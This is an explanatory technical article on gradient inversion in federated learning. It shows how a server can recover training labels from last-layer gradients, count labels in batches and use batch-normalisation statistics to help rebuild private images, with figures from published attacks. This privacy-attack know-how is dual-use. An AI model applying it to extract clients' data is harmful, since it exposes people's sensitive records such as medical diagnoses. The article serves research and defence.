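# Label and image leakage through last-layer gradients and batch-normalisation statistics in federated learning

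## What does a client share in federated learning, and how can images be rebuilt from it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. Clients may be phones holding messages and photographs, or hospitals holding scans. A central server sends each client the current model. The client works out from its own data how the model should change and sends back only that change, called the client update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the usual form of the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They argued that an update can never hold more information than the raw data and will generally hold much less. In a footnote, they acknowledged that if the model's inputs are counts of words, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user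 has typed. For image networks, they expected the sum of many gradients to be "a harder target", though still open to attack.

Researchers have since tested that expectation through gradient inversion, the rebuilding of training data from a client update. Two parts of the update have proved unusually revealing. The gradient of the network's final layer exposes the labels of the training images, and the statistics kept by batch-normalisation layers help to narrow down the images themselves. The question has already affected real projects. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose sensitive information in the providers' model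 weights, and the project ended without an extension. (That model used tables of patient data. The evidence for inversion is strongest for images.)

### One training round

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable weights. A loss function measures how badly the network predicts known answers. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

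In round $t$ the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. What happens next depends on the scheme. Under FedSGD, client $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over a single batch (in the original formulation, all $n_k$ of its examples) and sends $g_k$ to the server. The server averages the gradients in proportion to each client's share of the $n$ examples and takes one step with learning rate $\eta$:

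$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Under FedAvg, the client splits its data into minibatches of $B$ examples and passes through them $E$ times, updating its own copy of the weights after each minibatch. It then sends the final weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server, which averages the weights it receives. A client with 600 images, minibatches of 50 and 20 passes makes 240 updates before it sends anything. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than FedSGD. This helps a lot when clients are phones on slow connections.

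FedSGD gives the server an exact gradient, taken at weights the server knows. Under FedAvg, the server can subtract the weights it sent from the weights it received, but the difference combines many gradients, nearly all taken at intermediate weights the server never saw. The difference reduces to $-\eta g_k$, the FedSGD gradient up to a known factor, only when the client takes a single step. In their survey *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticise the attack literature for often assuming this single-step case, whereas practical clients run several passes of minibatch training.

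Gradients or weights are the bulk of the update. Many systems also send a small set of stored averages from the batch-normalisation layers.

### The last layer and the loss

An image classifier does most of its work in a long stack of layers that turn the picture into a feature vector $h$, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer is fully connected, meaning that every feature feeds every output. It computes one score, or logit, per class:

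$$z = Wh + b$$

Here $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ has one bias per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label $y$:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$$

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The label enters the calculation only at this point, directly after the last layer, so it is easy to read from that layer's gradient. For a single image, the signs of the gradient's bias entries are enough to identify the label.

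### Batch normalisation

Deep networks train faster if the numbers passing between layers stay in a steady range. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a layer that enforces this, and with it they matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps. In a convolutional network each layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels. For every channel the batch-normalisation layer gathers the $m$ activations across all images in the batch and all positions in the map, and computes their mean and variance:

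$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i-\mu)^2$$

These are the batch statistics. The layer then normalises each activation and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

With a batch of 16 images and feature maps of 56 by 56 positions, batch normalisation summarises each channel's 50,176 activations as two numbers, a mean and a variance. This loses most of the detail in each channel, but a deep network has thousands of channels, each with its own mean and variance.

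A finished model has to classify one picture at a time, and its answer shouldn't depend on which other pictures happen to be in the batch. So during training the layer also keeps running statistics, a moving average of the batch statistics. The rule in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, a widely used implementation, is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

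and likewise for the variance, with the momentum $\rho$ set to 0.1 by default. In training mode the layer normalises with the current batch's statistics and updates the running ones. In inference mode it normalises with the stored values and leaves them alone, so that it becomes a fixed linear rule. An attacker has to care which mode the client used. In training mode every image's activations depend on the rest of the batch, and anyone trying to reproduce the client's gradient must normalise as the client did.

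The running statistics look like a harmless long-run average, and after one local step they are not. The server knows $\mu_{\text{old}}$, because it sent that value out itself. Valadi and colleagues point out that it can therefore solve the momentum rule for the batch mean:

$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}}}{\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the private batch mean is $10\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\mu_{\text{old}}$. If the server sent 0.50 for a channel and got back 0.53, the batch mean in that channel was 0.80. The same method recovers the variance after a small correction, because PyTorch normalises with the biased variance (dividing by $m$) but stores the unbiased one (dividing by $m-1$). The inversion is exact for a single local step with known momentum. After several steps, the returned value blends several batches.

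In standard FedAvg, clients send the server their batch-normalisation means and variances. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, write the server's averaging step as one operation on the learned weights, means and variances. Some variants expose more. In the method from *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?* (2023), clients upload each layer's means and variances for the current batch. Other variants keep batch-normalisation parameters on the client. Du and colleagues regard access to the statistics as a strong assumption, because clients need not upload them and designers can replace the batch-normalisation layers. On their six-level scale of attacker assumptions, they rank only active tampering as less realistic. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), however, recorded updates from a real federated system for medical images in *Do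 Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, and counted the training statistics among the things a compromised server would hold. Whether the assumption holds depends on how each deployment is set up, which its operators can change.

### Two kinds of server

Most work on gradient inversion assumes an honest-but-curious server. Such a server follows the protocol and trains the intended model, but it also stores each client's update and analyses it afterwards, which clients cannot detect.

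A malicious server alters the model or the protocol to make clients leak more. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) explains that small changes can be enough. The input to a fully connected layer can be computed from that layer's gradient by simple division, so a server that places such a layer at the front of the network can recover a single image without any search. A subtler trick is to swap two classes' rows in the last layer. The model then confuses the two classes, so training on the client's correct label produces a larger and more informative gradient. Clients can often detect crude changes to the architecture by inspecting the model, but swapped rows are much harder to spot.

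Secure aggregation, one of two general protections that recur throughout the literature, is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. The server can still run its attack on that sum.

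Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence what an observer sees. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) gives the standard definition: a randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

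Smaller values of $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the constant in batch normalisation) and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. In deep learning, the usual method is to cap the size of each example's gradient and add random noise, which tends to reduce accuracy.

### Gradient matching

Gradient matching rebuilds an image by trial and error. The attacker, who knows the model's weights and the client's gradient, starts with a made-up image and computes the gradient it would have produced. The attacker then measures the mismatch with the client's gradient and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce it. Unlike in ordinary training, the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

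Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, put the attack in this form. They started from random noise for both the image $x'$ and the label $y'$ and adjusted the two together to minimise the squared distance between gradients:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x',y') - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x^*,y^*) \right\|^2$$

The starred pair is the client's private image and label. Because a label is a discrete choice, the attack replaces it with a vector of adjustable numbers passed through softmax. Minimising this objective means differentiating a gradient, which requires second derivatives. The usual ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, has a kink that interferes with these second derivatives, so the attacked networks used the smooth sigmoid function instead. The networks also had their strides (the steps by which convolutions shrink an image) removed,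 and their weights were random and untrained.

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on ordinary networks. They split the gradient into its length and its direction. The length, they argued, mostly reflects how far training has progressed, because a well-trained model yields small gradients for almost any image. The direction reflects how an image would change the model's predictions. So they matched direction only, using cosine distance, and added a penalty on the trial image:

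$$\min_{x} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x,y),\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x^*,y) \rangle}{\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x,y)\|\,\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x^*,y)\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. TV (total variation) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for static and small for natural pictures, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The label $y$ appears on both sides without a star because the authors assumed the attacker already knew it, citing earlier work that had computed it from the last layer. Valadi and colleagues note that the core objective has stayed essentially the same since. Later attacks differ mainly in what the attacker is assumed to know.

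### How to read the image scores

Researchers score a reconstruction by comparing it with the original image. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared pixel error (MSE) and equals $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$ decibels for pixel values between 0 and 1. A typical pixel is off by about 32% of the full range at 10 dB, 10% at 20 dB and 3% at 30 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each, so lower is better.

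*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang and Isola, 2018) introduced LPIPS because PSNR and SSIM often disagree with human judgements of which images look alike. Attack papers run into the same disagreement. Valadi and colleagues tested several modern networks on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They recovered coarse but recognisable structure from Swin-T, with an SSIM of 0.387. ConvNeXt-T gave only faint traces of colour but still scored 0.343, because SSIM also rewards getting the overall colour right. The score alone is weak evidence that a person would recognise the picture, so careful papers also print the reconstructed images.

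### The early results

On their adapted networks, Zhu and colleagues recovered small images of digits, objects and faces with a mean squared error below 0.03 on all four datasets, which corresponds to a PSNR above about 15 dB. An earlier method based on generative networks had errors above 0.2. They also rebuilt batches of up to eight images. Geiping and colleagues then ran the two approaches side by side on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes. The mean PSNR, in decibels, was:

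| Attack | Small smooth network, untrained | Small smooth network, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 46.25 | 13.24 | 10.29 | 6.90 |
| Cosine distance with total variation | 18.00 | 18.08 | 19.83 | 13.95 |

The older attack rebuilds images almost perfectly in the setting its inventors chose but fails on a trained ResNet, a standard deep architecture. The newer attack is never perfect but does better in all the other settings. Part of its gain comes from using a different optimiser, not from cosine distance. When components of the newer attack were changed one at a time on a trained ResNet-18, going back to squared distance cut the PSNR from 20.12 to 15.13 dB, going back to the old optimiser, L-BFGS, cut it to 5.13 dB, and dropping total variation cut it only to 19.96 dB.

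They also rebuilt single photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of full-size pictures, using the gradient of a trained 152-layer ResNet. Two photographs of fish came out clearly, but one of a black swan leaked almost nothing. From the averaged gradient of 100 small images, they recovered a handful of recognisable images and many unrecognisable ones. Under FedAvg, with an untrained network, they reached 25.05 dB for one image after five passes but only 14.66 dB for eight images in minibatches of two.

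These numbers led many people to believe that federated learning leaks pictures, and they refuted the idea that gradients are safe to share by default. But they relied on assumptions that favoured the attacker. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the published code behind *Inverting Gradients* gave the attacker the private batch's normalisation statistics as well as the labels. By 2025 Valadi and colleagues judged image reconstruction by gradient matching improbable for modern, performance-tuned networks under an honest-but-curious server, even with one image per batch. The 2019 and 2020 results are best read as proof that the attack can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it would.

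### Why labels and image size are the obstacles

An attacker who doesn't know the label has to search for the label and the image at once, and a wrong label pulls the pixels towards an image that could produce the same gradient under the wrong class. Batches make the search harder because a batch gradient is an average, which doesn't depend on the order of the images, so eight images have 40,320 equally good arrangements. Zhu and colleagues found that their optimiser stalled between such alternatives until they updated one image at a time. Knowing the labels removes much of this ambiguity by tying each trial image to a class. Huang and colleagues found that reconstructions of a batch of 16 images were worse when the attacker also had to find the labels.

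Repeated labels are still a problem. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) measured a high cosine similarity between the gradient of a single image and the gradient of a batch with the same label. An attack that matches gradient directions therefore has little information to tell such images apart. Geiping and colleagues avoided the problem in their FedAvg tests by using only images with different labels within a minibatch.

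The other obstacle is image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528, or 49 times as many. With sixteen such photographs, the attacker must infer 2.4 million unknowns from one averaged gradient. Large networks usually have more weights than that, so counting equations doesn't rule the attack out. But the gradient depends on the pixels in a strongly non-linear way, and very different images can produce almost the same gradient. Total variation helps only by penalising noise, so a smooth blur also scores well on it. Batch statistics are far more specific because they include a target mean and variance for every channel in every normalisation layer, which the private images match exactly and most wrong guesses don't.

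## Why does the last layer's gradient reveal a single label?

The missing label is much easier to remove than the other obstacle. If an update comes from a single image, the attacker can determine the label from the signs in the last layer's gradient, without searching for it.

### From the loss to the sign

Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$ gives the loss in terms of the logits:

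$$\mathcal{L} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, $z_c$. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the predicted probability $p_c$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $c$ is the true class and nothing otherwise. If we write the label as a one-hot vector $q$, with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else, both cases fit in one line:

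$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = p_c - q_c$$

Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry of $p - q$ for the true class lies between $-1$ and 0, and every other entry lies between 0 and 1. The true class therefore has the only negative entry. The entries sum to zero because $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1, so the magnitude of the negative entry equals the sum of the positive ones.

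The client doesn't send the gradient at the logits. It sends the gradients of the weights and biases, but these contain the same numbers. Since $z_c = W_c h + b_c$, where $W_c$ is the row of weights for class $c$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} = p_c - q_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_c} = (p_c - q_c)\,h^{\top}$$

The bias gradient equals the vector of probabilities minus labels. Each row of the weight gradient is the feature vector $h$ multiplied by one entry of the bias gradient.

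Suppose a model with three classes predicts probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the third class is correct. The bias gradient is (0.2, 0.5, −0.7), and the negative entry marks class 3. If the feature vector is (2, 0, 1), the three rows of the weight gradient are (0.4, 0, 0.2), (1.0, 0, 0.5) and (−1.4, 0, −0.7). Class 2 has the highest predicted probability, but this doesn't affect the signs. Training on a labelled image raises the score of its class relative to the others, and anyone who holds the gradient can see which class that is.

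### iDLG

Zhu and colleagues searched for the image and the label together. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, pointed out that searching for the label was unnecessary. Their attack first reads the label from the last layer's gradient, then holds it fixed and runs the same gradient matching over the pixels.

Their rule uses the weight gradient, so it doesn't need a bias. Every row is a multiple of the same feature vector. The true class's row has a negative multiplier and all the others have positive ones, so the true row points in the opposite direction to every other row. The attacker looks for the class $c$ that satisfies

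$$\nabla W_c \cdot \nabla W_j \le 0 \quad \text{for all } j \ne c$$

Zhao and colleagues ran both attacks 1,000 times on randomly initialised copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network. The share of labels each attack recovered was:

| Dataset | Classes | Joint search | iDLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 89.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 83.3% | 100% |
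| LFW (faces) | 5,749 | 79.1% | 100% |

The algebra already guarantees the 100% figures, so the joint search column is more informative. It shows how often an attacker would otherwise match gradients under the wrong class. Fixing the label also produced more accurate images on all three datasets. For one face image, iDLG needed about 90 iterations to reach the quality that the joint search reached in 200.

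The experiments used only untrained networks, but the derivation holds for any architecture and any weights, as long as the loss is cross-entropy with one-hot labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged the restriction that matters most in practice, which is that the server must have a separate gradient for each image.

### What changes without a bias term

The attacker can find the label by looking for the negative entry in the bias gradient. Some networks have no bias in the last layer, which leaves the attacker with only the rows $(p_c - q_c)h$. The sign of any number in a row depends on the feature as well as the label. If the feature vector in the three-class example were (2, −1), the rows would be (0.4, −0.2), (1.0, −0.5) and (−1.4, 0.7), and every row would contain a negative number.

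Non-negative features remove this ambiguity. ReLU and sigmoid never output a negative number, so after either function a row can contain negative numbers only if its multiplier is negative. *See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) adds up each row, because for a single image only the true class has a negative sum. An activation such as tanh produces features of both signs, so the attacker has to compare rows as iDLG does.

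Comparing rows identifies the true class only if at least three rows are non-zero. If only two are, they point in opposite directions and either could belong to the true class. This always happens in a two-class softmax model and can happen in larger ones. In *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Liang and He (2024) ran iDLG on a ResNet-50 and recovered 100% of labels on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on ImageNet, but only 95.6% on Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs. They traced the errors to randomly initialised models that gave a wrong class a probability of almost 1. The gradient then has a row $h$ for the wrong class, a row $-h$ for the right one, and zeros elsewhere. An attacker could still identify the right class from a bias gradient, or by knowing that the features are non-negative, as they are in a standard ResNet-50. According to Wang and colleagues,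 such extreme errors disappear after just a few epochs of training.

### Recovering the feature vector

The last layer gives away more than the label. Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient cancels the multiplier and leaves the feature vector:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W_c}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b_c} = \frac{(p_c - q_c)\,h^{\top}}{p_c - q_c} = h^{\top}$$

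In the example, (−1.4, 0, −0.7) divided by −0.7 is (2, 0, 1). The same division works for any class with a non-zero entry, but the true class is the safest choice when rounding error matters, because its entry always has the largest absolute value.

Geiping and colleagues proved that the division works for any fully connected layer with a bias, wherever it sits in the network, provided at least one entry of the gradient at its output is non-zero. In a network made only of such layers, the division recovers the input image. In a convolutional classifier, it recovers the features just before the last layer, which describe the image's content but are not pixels. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, use the division as a first step to recover the pixels. They recover the input to the first fully connected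 layer, multiply that layer's bias gradient by its transposed weights to get the gradient with respect to that input, then work backwards through the convolutional layers one at a time. With a batch, the division returns only a combination of the inputs (*Cutting Through Privacy*, 2025).

Removing the bias blocks the division, but the rows of the weight gradient are still multiples of $h$, so the attacker is missing only the scale. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) proposed removing the bias from every fully connected layer and found only a marginal effect on accuracy.

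### Soft labels

Everything so far assumes a one-hot label, but many image classifiers are trained on softer targets. Label smoothing takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the target from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes, so the true class has a target of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/C$ and every other class has $\alpha/C$. Mixup blends two training images, say 60% of one and 40% of the other, and blends their labels in the same proportions.

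The gradient at the logits is still $p_c - q_c$, because the derivation requires only that the targets sum to 1. But the true class's entry may no longer be negative, and the others may no longer be positive. Take ten classes with $\alpha = 0.1$, so that the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the rest. Suppose the model gives the true class 0.80, one rival 0.16, and the other eight classes 0.005 each. The gradient is then −0.11 for the true class, +0.15 for the rival and −0.005 for each of the others. Only the rival's entry differs in sign from the rest, so iDLG would choose the wrong class. Mixup causes a different problem, because a rule that returns a single class can't describe an image that is 60% one class and 40% another, even when the signs are informative.

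If the last layer has a bias, the attacker can avoid this problem with the algebra already given. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $h$ whatever the targets are. Running $h$ through the last layer gives $p$, and subtracting the bias gradient from $p$ gives the soft label $q$ exactly. Wang and colleagues set out to solve the harder case, a last layer without a bias.

### Reducing the label vector to one number

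Write $g_c$ for row $c$ of the weight gradient and choose any non-zero row $g_r$. Since $g_r = (p_r - q_r)h^{\top}$, the feature vector is $\lambda g_r$ for one particular number, $\lambda = 1/(p_r - q_r)$. The attacker doesn't know $\lambda$, but can try values and compute the label that each would imply:

$$\hat q_c(\lambda) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\lambda W g_r^{\top}\right)_c - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{g_c}{g_r}$$

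The ratio $g_c/g_r$ is a single number because the rows are parallel. At the correct $\lambda$, the first term is $p_c$ and the second is $p_c - q_c$, so their difference is $q_c$. For ImageNet, this reduces a search over 1,000 label entries to a search over one scalar, $\lambda$, which also determines the feature vector.

The attacker still has to recognise the correct $\lambda$. Checking that the implied label sums to 1, as a valid label must, doesn't help, because Wang and colleagues proved that it does so for every $\lambda$. Checking that the label has no negative entries can still leave many candidates. In their ten-class example, every $\lambda$ from −2.00 to −1.33 gave a label that passed this test and fit the last layer's gradient equally well, and the largest entry in these labels ranged from about 0.50 to 0.75.

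The attacker needs to know what kind of label to expect. Under label smoothing, all the label's entries except the largest are equal, and under mixup, all except the largest two are zero. Wang and colleagues look for the $\lambda$ that makes the variance of the remaining entries zero. They first use L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that moves downhill from a starting point. On trained networks it can stop at a false minimum (in one case at 2.24, when the correct value was 4.27). If it fails, they switch to particle swarm optimisation, which tests many scattered values at once.

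On a ResNet-50, with 1,000 test cases per dataset, the method recovered at least 99.1% of smoothed labels and 97.6% of mixup labels across CIFAR-100, Flowers-17 and ImageNet. The smoothing strength was drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 for each image and was not an input to the attack. The lowest recovery rate in the other tests was 88.3%, for mixup on an untrained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and it rose to 98.9% after training.

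They then tested how much the label matters for rebuilding CIFAR-10 images from LeNet's gradient. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for four ways of supplying the label:

| Setting | True soft label | Recovered by scalar search | One-hot label from iDLG | Searched with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, squared distance, untrained | 28.27 | 28.24 | 10.70 | 24.26 |
| Mixup, squared distance, trained | 19.28 | 19.29 | 9.34 | 16.93 |
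| Mixup, cosine distance, untrained | 25.76 | 25.81 | 23.01 | 26.45 |
| Mixup, cosine distance, trained | 24.56 | 24.67 | 15.51 | 22.71 |
| Smoothing, squared distance, untrained | 21.33 | 20.94 | 10.64 | 18.98 |
| Smoothing, squared distance, trained | 11.70 | 11.61 | 8.72 | 11.86 |
| Smoothing, cosine distance, untrained | 23.13 | 23.06 | 22.89 | 24.09 |
| Smoothing, cosine distance, trained | 18.99 | 18.98 | 17.40 | 18.56 |

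The recovered label works as well as the true one in every row. Its advantage over a one-hot label is large for squared distance on untrained networks and almost zero for cosine distance with smoothing. This is probably because an untrained model predicts nearly equal probabilities, so smoothing scales the vector $p - q$ by about $1-\alpha$ with little change in its direction, and cosine distance ignores length. On the trained network with smoothing and squared distance, even the true label gives only 11.70 dB, so something other than the label limits the attack there.

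The recovered features also improved image reconstruction. When Wang and colleagues matched the feature vector instead of the last layer's gradient, the PSNR for mixup with squared distance rose from 29.04 to 34.18 dB. For a network of four fully connected layers, they could reconstruct the input by algebra alone, even though the network had no biases. Over 100 images, the PSNR averaged 51.30 dB with smoothing and 66.80 dB with mixup.

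The scalar search gives an attacker no basis for choosing among the possible labels without knowing whether the client used smoothing, mixup or something else. A well-trained model can also make $p_r$ so close to $q_r$ that $\lambda$ falls outside the search range. Widening the range makes the search slower and produces false answers, because a very large $\lambda$ drives the softmax towards a one-hot vector, which also has zero variance outside its largest entry. The search tolerates some noise in the last layer's gradient. On an untrained ResNet-18, it recovered all 100 test labels at a noise variance of 0.01, but at a variance of 0.1 it recovered only 45 with Gaussian noise and 36 with Laplace noise. Most importantly, the search requires the gradient of a single image, because the rows are all multiples of one feature vector only in that case.

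## How are labels counted in a batch-averaged gradient?

Clients usually train on batches and send a gradient averaged over every image in the batch. The attacker then has to work out which classes are present and how many images each one has. This information can be sensitive in itself. Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022) point out in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* that the labels in a hospital's model may be diagnoses. An attacker who wants the images also needs the counts, to give every trial image the right label.

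### What averaging destroys and what it keeps

For a batch of $B$ images, numbered by $i$, row $c$ of the last layer's weight gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_c} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(p_c^{(i)} - q_c^{(i)}\right)h^{(i)\top}$$

With one image, all the rows were multiples of a single feature vector. With a batch, each row is a different mixture of $B$ feature vectors, so comparing the directions of rows, as iDLG does, no longer singles out a class. The signs are also less reliable. An image of a cat adds a negative multiple of its features to the cat row, but every other image adds a positive multiple of its own. If the positive terms are larger, the row looks as if the batch contained no cats.

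Even after averaging, a negative number in a class's row of the gradient proves that the batch contains that class, provided the features are non-negative, as they are after ReLU or sigmoid. This is because a class that is absent from the batch receives no negative terms. If a row has no negative numbers, the class may be absent, or its negative terms may have been too small to outweigh the positive ones.

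### GradInversion's rule

Adding up each row and looking for negative sums is the obvious way to extend the single-image rule. Yin and colleagues found a more sensitive test for their attack, GradInversion. They take the smallest entry in each row, over all features $m$:

$$s_c = \min_m \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{c,m}}$$

They then return the $B$ classes with the smallest $s_c$. Any row with a negative sum has a negative entry, but a row with a negative entry can still have a positive sum.

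Suppose a batch holds two images and the last layer has two features. The first image belongs to class $c$, has features (1, 4), and gets a probability of 0.8 for $c$, so its multiplier is −0.2. The second belongs to another class, has features (5, 0), and gets a probability of 0.4 for $c$, so its multiplier is 0.4. Row $c$ is the average of (−0.2, −0.8) and (2, 0), which is (0.9, −0.4). The sum is 0.5, so the sum rule misses the class, but the minimum of −0.4 shows that the class is present. The minimum is negative because the second feature is strong in the first image and absent from the other. A real last layer has hundreds or thousands of features, so most images have a few that are nearly absent from the rest of the batch.

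Yin and colleagues tested both rules on 10,000 random ImageNet images, divided into batches in which no label appeared twice. Their main network was a trained ResNet-50. Both rules were perfect on single images. For larger batches, the percentage of labels each rule recovered was:

| Rule and images | Batch of 8 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, training images | 99.56 | 99.29 | 98.79 | 97.88 |
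| Sum, training images | 95.89 | 89.88 | 84.51 | 80.53 |
| Minimum, validation images | 99.47 | 99.19 | 98.21 | 98.11 |
| Sum, validation images | 96.08 | 90.32 | 82.27 | 82.13 |

For a batch of 96 training images, the minimum rule gets about two labels wrong and the sum rule about 19.

### Repeated labels

The rule always returns $B$ different classes. If a class occurs three times, the rule lists it once and fills the other two places with classes that aren't in the batch. Yin and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that a batch generally has no repeats when it contains far fewer images than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

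The argument holds only for small batches. If every class is equally likely, a random batch of 8 has no repeated labels 97% of the time. This falls to 32% for a batch of 48, the largest from which GradInversion rebuilt images, and to below 1% for a batch of 96. On average, a random batch of 96 contains about 92 different classes, so the rule must get at least four labels wrong, however well it ranks them. Repeats are even more likely in federated learning, because one client's data often come mostly from a few classes.

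Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, measured the effect of repeated labels on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs. GradInversion's rule recovered 62.30% of the labels when one class appeared seven times, and 49.39% when one appeared nine times. The most it could have recovered was 62.5% and 50%, so nearly all the errors came from the repeats. They also found that a single wrong label can greatly reduce the quality of the rebuilt images. GradInversion reached a PSNR of 19.96 dB when all 16 labels differed, but only 10.64 dB when one label appeared twice. Their own attack, which assigned the repeated label correctly, still reached 19.12 dB. An accuracy of 98% per label is therefore less useful for rebuilding images than it sounds, because a large batch will usually contain at least one wrong label.

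A later attack, *AFGI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), keeps the negative-sign rule and adds a step for repeated labels. It first lists the classes that show a negative sign, without repeats. If the list is shorter than the batch, some class must have occurred more than once. The attack then sums the last layer's gradient across the classes, scales up the result, and feeds it through a copy of the network's final block, pooling layer and last layer. The classes with the highest scores are the candidates for repetition. *AFGI* reports up to 20% better label accuracy than earlier attacks, using a pre-trained ResNet-50 and making no assumption about repeats. Such a large improvement would be impossible over a rule that was already 98% accurate, so the figures in the table above can't describe batches with repeated labels. However, no equation connects *AFGI*'s scores to the number of times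 a class occurs.

### The counting identity

Such an equation does exist, and it follows directly from the single-image result. The bias gradient for one image is $p_c - q_c$. Averaged over the batch, the first term becomes the mean predicted probability for class $c$, written $\bar p_c$. The second is 1 for every image of class $c$ and 0 for the rest, so its average is $n_c/B$, where $n_c$ is the number of images of class $c$:

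$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} = \bar p_c - \frac{n_c}{B}$$

Rearranging gives the count:

$$n_c = B\left(\bar p_c - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c}\right)$$

If a batch of four images with three classes has mean predicted probabilities of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and a bias gradient of (−0.1, 0.35, −0.25), subtracting the gradient from the probabilities gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). Multiplying by the batch size of four gives label counts of (2, 0, 2).

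The identity is exact for any architecture and any weights, provided that the loss is cross-entropy with one-hot labels. A negative bias entry reveals that a class is present, but the entry is negative only if the class's share of the batch is larger than its mean predicted probability. With the same probabilities but counts of (1, 1, 2), the bias gradient would be (0.15, 0.10, −0.25), so the first two classes would have positive entries even though both are in the batch. An untrained model gives every class a probability of about $1/C$, so a class that appears once still has a negative entry as long as the batch has fewer images than there are classes. Sign rules therefore suit ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, much better than MNIST, which has ten.

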